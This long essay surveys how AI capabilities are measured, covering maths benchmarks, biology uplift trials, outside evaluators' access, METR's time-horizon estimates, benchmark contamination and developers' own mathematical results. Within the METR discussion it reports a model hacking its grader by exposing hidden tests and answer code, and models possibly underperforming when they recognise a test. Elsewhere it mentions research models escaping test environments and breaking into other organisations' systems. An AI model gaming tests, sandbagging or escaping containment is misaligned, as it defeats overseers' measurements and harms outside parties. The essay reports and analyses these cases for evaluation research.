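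Ten problems are too few to measure ProofCouncil's advantage over Astra. If they count as a random sample, ProofCouncil's nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and Astra's seven with a rate from about 35% to 93%. Comparing the two entries problem by problem helps a little. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores that differ on four problems. ProofCouncil solved three that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those four, and ProofCouncil would win at least three of them 31% of the time (5 in 16).

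In June, leaving aside the server failure, ProofCouncil won both problems on which it and the direct query differed. Adding these to the earlier round's results gives five wins out of six, which would happen by luck about 11% of the time. That is suggestive, but the harness and the models had changed between rounds, so the total combines two different comparisons.

The difference in cost also complicates the comparison. For $1,888, someone could have run GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems 52 times. Nobody reported how well that would work, but the results on the Leipzig questions suggest that it might work well if someone could pick out the correct proofs. Much of what ProofCouncil adds may be this ability to reject bad proofs.

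The test also did not compare outsiders with the developer's best effort. In June, OpenAI entered a single prompt, supplied by Mehtaab Sawhney, who worked there by then. Its researchers had already used their own mathematical harness in the GPT-5 case studies, but they did not enter one in the test. First Proof therefore shows that careful work gets more out of a model than a plain query does, and that outsiders can do this work, but not that they do it better than OpenAI's staff would have.

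Jiang and colleagues, most of them at UCLA, later tried the October problems on a new harness called Ansatz, which used GPT-6 Astra without web access. It produced answers to the same nine problems that ProofCouncil had solved. Another copy of the model accepted those answers, but no mathematician has graded them. That matters because, in an experiment from the same project, copies of a model reviewed 831 of their own intermediate claims and rejected 3, but a separate copy checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so the result does not give an overall error rate, but it suggests that a model accepts too many of its own claims.

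### Biology: written tests and novices

In biology, the easiest test to run is a written exam. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists who could search the internet correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then its strongest reasoning model, answered 43.8% correctly.

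OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (December 2025) covers physics, chemistry and biology. Former medallists of science olympiads wrote 100 short questions for it, and scientists with doctorates wrote 60 longer research tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the short questions and 25% on the research tasks. A model marked the research answers against the scientists' marking schemes. This costs much less than bringing thirty experts to a meeting, but a good idea earns little credit if the scheme's writer did not expect it.

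An *uplift trial* tests whether people do better work with a model's help, which neither exam shows. It compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some with language models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted using only the internet.

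The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. In mathematics, by contrast, a team that knew both the subject and the models got more out of them than a plain query did. Inviting more people will not help a developer much in finding the limits of what its model can do unless some of them know how to use it well. Trials with novices are better for learning what ordinary users will achieve.

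All of those tasks took place on a computer, but in a study at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, nonexperts made insulin with AI guidance. Making a physical product is stronger evidence than answering an exam question correctly, because people have to carry out the instructions as well as obtain them. But scientists have made insulin in bacteria since the 1970s and have described the process many times, so this result is weaker evidence about products that are poorly documented. Measuring how much the AI contributed would also require a comparison with similar people using a textbook and a search engine.

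*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with language models or with only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial shows that high scores on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work, but it used models from mid-2025 and does not show what novices could do with those of late 2026.

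### Questions nobody thought to ask

Controlled tests confirm and measure a capability more often than they discover one, because their designers start by deciding what to measure. The virologists who wrote exam questions, for example, already suspected that models knew some practical virology, and they learned from the exam how much.

First Proof covers only a small part of mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they had no concrete proposal for testing it. Somebody had also already found a proof of a few pages for each of their problems, an assurance that few researchers ever have.

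The ProofCouncil team tried their harness without that guarantee. They collected 30 open problems by asking everyone in ETH Zurich's mathematics department and adding some from other institutions. The researchers who had sent the problems reviewed 21 of the answers. They judged five to be complete solutions and two promising, and found useful partial progress in another eight. Four answers made little progress, and two solved easier problems than the researchers had meant. The confirmed success rate was 5 in 30, or 17%, far below the scores on First Proof.

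Tests can still produce surprising results if the answers are open-ended and experts read them. A multiple-choice exam could not have revealed ProofCouncil's new route through the heat equation. In the trial with open problems, Schmitt and colleagues report one complete solution that used an unexpected approach and went well beyond what the researcher who chose the problem had hoped to get from the project. That researcher could see that the answer was better than the question required.

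## What testing before launch can show about where a model stands

First Proof's June round allowed only models that anyone could pay for. Before a model goes on sale, outsiders can test it only if its developer invites them, and many of those it invites are professional evaluators. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. To find these, they have to measure how well the model writes code or how much biology it knows, so when the model launches, their reports may be the only outside measurements of what it can do.

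### What evaluators get

METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone could download. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and computing credits.

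OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the work of the company's outside assessors, all of whom it offers to pay. Some run their own tests on an early version of a model, while others review the company's methods. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss further to see how dangerous someone could make it. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise the experiment and changed parts of it in response. For GPT-5, it invited specialists to try their own biology projects with a version that would answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

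The biology exercise resembles the case studies by early users, because the specialists chose the projects. But OpenAI chose the question, which was how far a novice would get, and collected the answers by survey. A specialist who noticed that the model was unusually good at reading microscope images could have reported this in the survey only if the form had space for comments.

The time available limits how deeply evaluators can test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, describes automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two developing prompts and tools for that model. The most thorough testing, which can include an uplift trial, takes several weeks. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts its report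 before it gets the model. This makes it harder for evaluators to change their methods to suit the results, but it also means they choose most of their questions before they see the model.

Evaluators usually need permission to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released allow evaluators to use their results for research if they first submit the text for approval. The model's outputs remain confidential until that version is released to the public, so someone who tested an early version that was never released would need written permission to quote any of its answers. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

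METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it wrote. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it reports that it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

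### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time separately, because a company may be generous with one and not with another. One company may let evaluators train a model further but tell them nothing about how it was built, while another shares its internal test results but allows only a week. Generous terms on one do not fully make up for poor terms on another. A team with three days, for example, can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

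With *black-box* access, evaluators can send prompts and read the replies, and sometimes also the chain of thought the model wrote before answering. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. If a model gives the right one-word answer to a question a probability of 1%, an evaluator who sees only replies would have to ask about 100 times, on average, to see that answer once, while one who sees the probabilities could read off the 1% after asking once. With *white-box* access, evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal values while it runs.

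Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters, and the chain of thought | Outline of training topics, the standing instructions given to the model, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
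| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's own data | Detailed description of internal test methods, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, design of the harness | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues drew up the levels partly to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. By their account, companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The Code is more exact about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If the risk and the type of test call for it, evaluators should also get the training data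 and earlier test results. For monitoring after release, they should get the version with the fewest safeguards. Matching the Code to the three levels takes some interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could read it differently.

Companies have often allowed much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a quarter of the Code's period. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection had a usage limit. Evaluators on a shared connection cannot repeat a large test to check the result, or try a second harness when the first one fails.

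### Why METR could not set an upper limit for o1-preview

METR's evaluation of o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, is dated 12 September 2024, the day the model was released. On tasks that required a model to act on its own or do AI research, METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had already evaluated. METR also said it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.

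OpenAI's own figures suggested that o1-preview was a large advance, at least in mathematics. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that it solved 44.6% of the problems in the AIME, an exam for the brightest American high-school students, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. Evaluators would see a disappointing score if this improvement did not carry over to the kind of work in METR's tasks, but also if it did and METR's harness failed to bring it out.

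A test can set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because nobody can try every prompt, harness and amount of computing. Scores can depend greatly on how many attempts the model gets and how its final answer is chosen. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose from 1,000 attempts.

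The difference was larger in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 solutions to each problem. Under that limit, the model scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. An evaluator who kept to the contest rules would have reported average performance, even though a customer with enough money and a way to check solutions automatically could have gotten gold-medal results.

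Evaluators can get closer to the upper limit of what a model can do by using advantages that most later users will not have, such as a version that never refuses and the chance to train it on the task. If the model still fails, ordinary users are less likely to succeed. UK AISI used both methods but still thought it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined person could get from a model. It also recommended retesting when someone publishes a better harness, because this can change what a model can do long after its release.

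A hospital deciding whether to use a model may need only a lower limit on what the model can do, because it needs to know what it can rely on the model for. A developer that wants to know everything its model can do has a harder problem that a few weeks of testing by one more team will not solve. Charnock and colleagues think that longer and deeper access would reduce the number of missed capabilities. They are very likely right, but they have in mind dangerous capabilities that evaluators already know to look for.

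### GPT-5.6 Sol and a range from 11 to 270 hours

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was fuller than what testers described in their complaints to Axios. OpenAI gave METR the final version and one without the usual safeguards, let it read the raw chain of thought, answered a questionnaire about risks, and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. This access is close to AL1, since METR did not list any way to train the model or see its probabilities.

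METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person, runs the model on all of them, and works out the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, though the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

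GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

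The figures vary so much partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a handful of attempts can change the estimate a lot. The cheating shows skill in finding and exploiting flaws, but it does not show that the model could have done the assigned work.

Improving the tests can change the estimate of a model's ability even when the model itself has not changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set and replaced its testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Even a lower limit on a model's ability is an estimate that can turn out to be too high.

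A further problem is that models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher who spoke to Axios. METR saw a good deal of this in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. A model that recognises a test might hold back and appear weaker than it is, or search for the scoring program and appear stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports explain how the evaluators checked for shortcuts, refusals and test material in the training data. METR's three estimates are a good example, because they show how much the result depends on one decision about scoring.

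METR's own measurements did not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR still concluded that it was not, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

### Testing a version that is already out of date

OpenAI already had a better model when METR published its results for o1-preview. On the day OpenAI launched o1-preview, it published scores for both that model and the unfinished o1. On the AIME math exam, o1 solved about 11 of 15 problems and o1-preview about 7. In programming contests, o1 ranked above 89% of competitors and o1-preview above 62%.

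The gap was much smaller in science. On a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, o1 scored 77.3% and o1-preview 73.3%. When each model gave its most common answer from 64 attempts at the biology questions, o1-preview did better, scoring 73.7% to o1's 68.4%. Adding a fixed amount to o1-preview's results would therefore not have predicted o1's. Part of the gap may come from thinking time, since OpenAI generally tested o1 at the maximum thinking-time setting and did not give the setting for o1-preview.

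Before the full o1 came out in December 2024, the US and UK governments' testing institutes evaluated "a version of" it in biology, cybersecurity and software (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They specified "a version of" because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before they release it.

This makes it hard to give evaluators both more time and the right model. If they need 20 business days before launch, they have to start with the version that exists four weeks earlier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this version may differ too much from the released one. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a similar model that was available sooner, but nobody had settled how similar the two would need to be. Evaluators could instead do most of their tests on an early version and repeat a few on the final one, as long as the developer allowed a few days between finishing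 the model and launching it.

Results also become outdated after they are published. Using its enlarged task set, METR calculated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If that continued, a six-month-old result would describe a model with roughly a quarter of the newest one's time horizon. Outsiders may also be unable to use the newest model. In First Proof's February round, OpenAI's unreleased model did better than the public ones.

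Some evaluators want to start testing much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a model can do harm during training or internal tests. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, with the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company said that outside groups could assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this announcement named no partner and set no terms of access.

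Four groups had access on OpenAI's premises by November, but they were there to study alignment and safeguards. If capability evaluators got similar terms, they could follow one model as it improved and measure how far a released version trailed the company's internal one. They could also see which abilities appeared late in training, which a single test before launch cannot show. But under contracts like the ones OpenAI has published, they would need the company's permission to share their findings.

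### Test questions wear out

Evaluators can't always reuse a test question, because the next model may have trained on the answer. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, which for a time was the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems is based on a real fault in public software that somebody had already repaired. A model gets a description of the fault and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after paying software engineers to remove bad problems from an older collection. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

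OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company examined 138 problems its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct work. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, even a perfect programmer could score only 83.6% on the full benchmark. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further improvement.

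OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. When GPT-5.2 got a short hint about one problem, it reproduced the original repair. It had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this setting had probably been added in a later version of the software, which it could not have worked out from programming skill alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark as flawed.

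OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Some had such weak checks that an incomplete repair could pass. The leading models' score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. The models almost certainly improved a great deal over that period, but the scores do not show by how much.

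New, private questions are the obvious remedy, and First Proof writes ten for every round, but they can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw might cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Evaluators reveal a private question to the developer when they put it to the model, unless the developer agrees not to keep a record. UK AISI asked for such guarantees, and OpenAI has offered some assessors a connection that stores no data. Outside researchers' unpublished results can supply private questions, as they did in the test of Google's co-scientist. A developer could pay people to write them, as OpenAI does for some tests, but its staff may then know the questions.

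### What outsiders can check for themselves

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science in August 2026, the security researcher Thorsten Holz complained that the most important findings about advanced AI are the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but wrote that outside them "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

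METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did investigate one of these cases, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. So outsiders can check such an account if the developer gives them access. Holz's complaint is harder to answer without that access, and no outsiders have had it for most claims about unreleased models.

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees a model's token probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and that full records of biology tests could help someone trying to make a weapon. Evaluators can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, accidentally gave the models internet access by setting up the test environment wrongly.

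These reasons justify withholding a model's weights or the steps for making a toxin, but they do not explain why a company would withhold how many times it tried a problem, which version it used or whether its staff helped. Mathematicians could check the First Proof solutions from OpenAI's unreleased model line by line without using the model, but they had no independent way to learn how many wrong proofs the model had written first. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is even harder to check, because there is no finished work to examine.

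In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's former policy lead Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors accept that many details should stay secret, but do not think companies should assess themselves. They propose a compromise in which independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. They describe four levels of assurance, of which current practice reaches the first at best and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Even a good audit may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

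I think Holz is right about the present situation, and I think secrecy is a reason to choose inspectors carefully rather than do without them. But inspectors need to be able to annoy the company they inspect. Chan told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and he blamed this for the short tests and limited connections. Anthropic announced in September that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to evaluate it from inside. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

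## What developers find by testing unreleased models themselves

Developers can learn what a private model can do without help from inspectors or customers. In the second half of 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic used their companies' models to settle famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, in several cases with a model that nobody outside the company could use. This is the strongest evidence that developers can discover a model's abilities without outside researchers, at least in one field.

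OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of Astra had found that summer, using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

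On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

### About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. They fell into 372 families of results, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, and the company had tried about 4,000 problems to get them. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems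 it tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, probably for a different selection of problems.

Most of these results took the staff very little work. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one copy of the model, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole trial cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Few mathematics departments could afford that, but a mathematician stuck on one of these problems could have afforded a single attempt.

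OpenAI's staff succeeded because they had the model, not because they were skilled at elicitation. Most of their lead came from the *model access gap*, the difference between the models a developer's staff can use and those outsiders can use. This weakens the case for outside researchers, because bringing out the ability didn't require a sophisticated harness or years of experience in the field. It also suggests that outsiders would have found the ability very quickly if OpenAI had put the model on sale, since mathematicians would have immediately tried their favourite problems on it.

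OpenAI ran the same procedure on thousands of problems, so it knows how often the model fails. It could not easily have learned this from scattered users, who posted successes in 2025 and early 2026 without anyone knowing the failure rate. The trial also disproves the stronger of the developers' claims, that they learn what a model can do in mathematics only after outside mathematicians have used it.

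Two well-known results in the release are poor examples of what one prompt can do, because OpenAI did not get them by its standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. The other concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, it is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that the real part is never above 7/8, which by symmetry means it is never below 1/8.

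The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. When x is 10¹⁶, that bound is about 10¹⁴, and the full hypothesis would reduce it to about 10⁸. Leech and colleagues suspect that the 199-page proof took far more than three hours of computing.

### How much a computer had checked

OpenAI could publish so much at once partly because a computer had checked many of the proofs. On 10 October Leech and colleagues counted complete proofs in Lean for 42% of the results, and OpenAI promised to add more. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, estimated in its post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers had such proofs. Models now do much of the translation into Lean. Also in November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described how this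 was changing the field.

A Lean proof can be correct and still prove a different statement from the one intended. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta result, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. The risk is greater for a problem that needs a page of new definitions.

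OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. These 17 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 papers in four days. Constantin reported that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that anyone had checked all the results properly.

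Mistakes can also spread from one manuscript to another. In one 62-page paper, the model addressed a question related to Hilbert's tenth problem: whether any algorithm can tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The model's answer for fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

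### Levent Alpöge at Anthropic

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model was working during the football World Cup final.

The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. One such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches area near each point, is 1 everywhere. The map also has an inverse made of polynomials, which takes (x, y) to (x − y², y). According to the conjecture, a polynomial map always has such an inverse if its determinant is a constant other than zero. Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that has such a determinant but no polynomial inverse.

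The map was hard to find but is fairly easy to check. Anyone with the formula can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points go to the same place, which means the map has no inverse. Other people posted computer checks the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) then verified the map independently using Isabelle, another proof-checking program. It notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

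On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about six weeks after OpenAI's model had ruled out a quarter of the range. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it the next day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who does not work at Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

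These checks partly answer Thorsten Holz's complaint about claims that outsiders cannot verify. Rubinstein did not need access to the model, because whether a Lean proof is complete does not depend on who produced it. But he could not learn from the proof how many attempts had failed or how much Alpöge had contributed.

Alpöge seems to have contributed a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As in Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT on Nesterov's method, a specialist guided the model, which did things it might not have done for someone else. Because Alpöge already worked for the developer, his results are better evidence that a developer can do without outsiders than that it can do without experts.

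### What people elsewhere still contributed

A model can attempt 4,000 open questions only because mathematicians have spent decades finding gaps in what they know and stating them precisely enough for someone else to fill. Models may be taking over some of the work of ranking open problems by importance. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, and the release covered 90 of them. A developer needs mathematicians to write the questions, but it can copy published ones without giving those mathematicians access to the model.

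Finding earlier work matters more for judging a model's ability, and a computer check can't help with it. A proof that a model reproduces from an obscure paper in its training data, as GPT-5 probably did with Noga Alon's, passes in Lean just as easily as a new one. The 372 families cover most broad areas of mathematics, so a company would need a very large staff to know the literature on all of them.

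Specialists can also judge how surprising a result is. Leech and colleagues suggest that the zeta proof had little originality, since its main step, according to its write-up, was making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Both judgments could be right. If so, OpenAI's model may be especially good at combining known methods that people had not managed to combine, which OpenAI could not have learned just by verifying the proof in Lean.

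People also have to make the results understandable. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper on two problems that their field had long used to judge how hard other problems are. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed that nobody could lower these exponents by any fixed amount.

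*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This saves almost no time in practice. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n to the power 1.9992. But the proofs that relied on the assumption took even this small improvement to be impossible, so their conclusions are no longer supported.

In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Anthropic already knew by then that its model could refute the two assumptions, so the two researchers added more to knowledge of algorithms than to Anthropic's knowledge of its model.

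Many mathematicians consider this work at least as valuable as the original proof. At a Harvard summit in October, 32 people from universities, government and industry discussed how research should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also recommends that authors understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, adding, "Neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility."

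Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. But he has no doubt that if the right people came to understand the new ideas in all 372 cases, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. He acknowledges that one could also leave the understanding to AI models.

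### What mathematicians asked for

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding.

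OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study hosts. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The mathematician Hairer (2026), also a member, stressed in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members take no money and have signed nothing that restricts what they can say, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

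The group asked mathematicians how a company should release results like OpenAI's and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality" of respondents. Under these recommendations, a responsible mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. Most of the recommendations apply to papers that nobody understands yet. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the advice.

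| What AGMAI asked of AI companies | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and said it was working to release the model |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimated it in ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
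| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and continued to look for alternatives |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let existing nonprofits decide who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The request about failures is the most useful one for judging capability, and OpenAI went a good part of the way towards meeting it. In August it had not said how many attempts it made, but the 4,000 attempts and 372 results now give at least a rough failure rate. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, was therefore too harsh when he complained the day after the release that "We know nothing about the failure rate". Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, had a stronger case about the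 method, since OpenAI did not explain how the model was built or how it had trained on mathematics.

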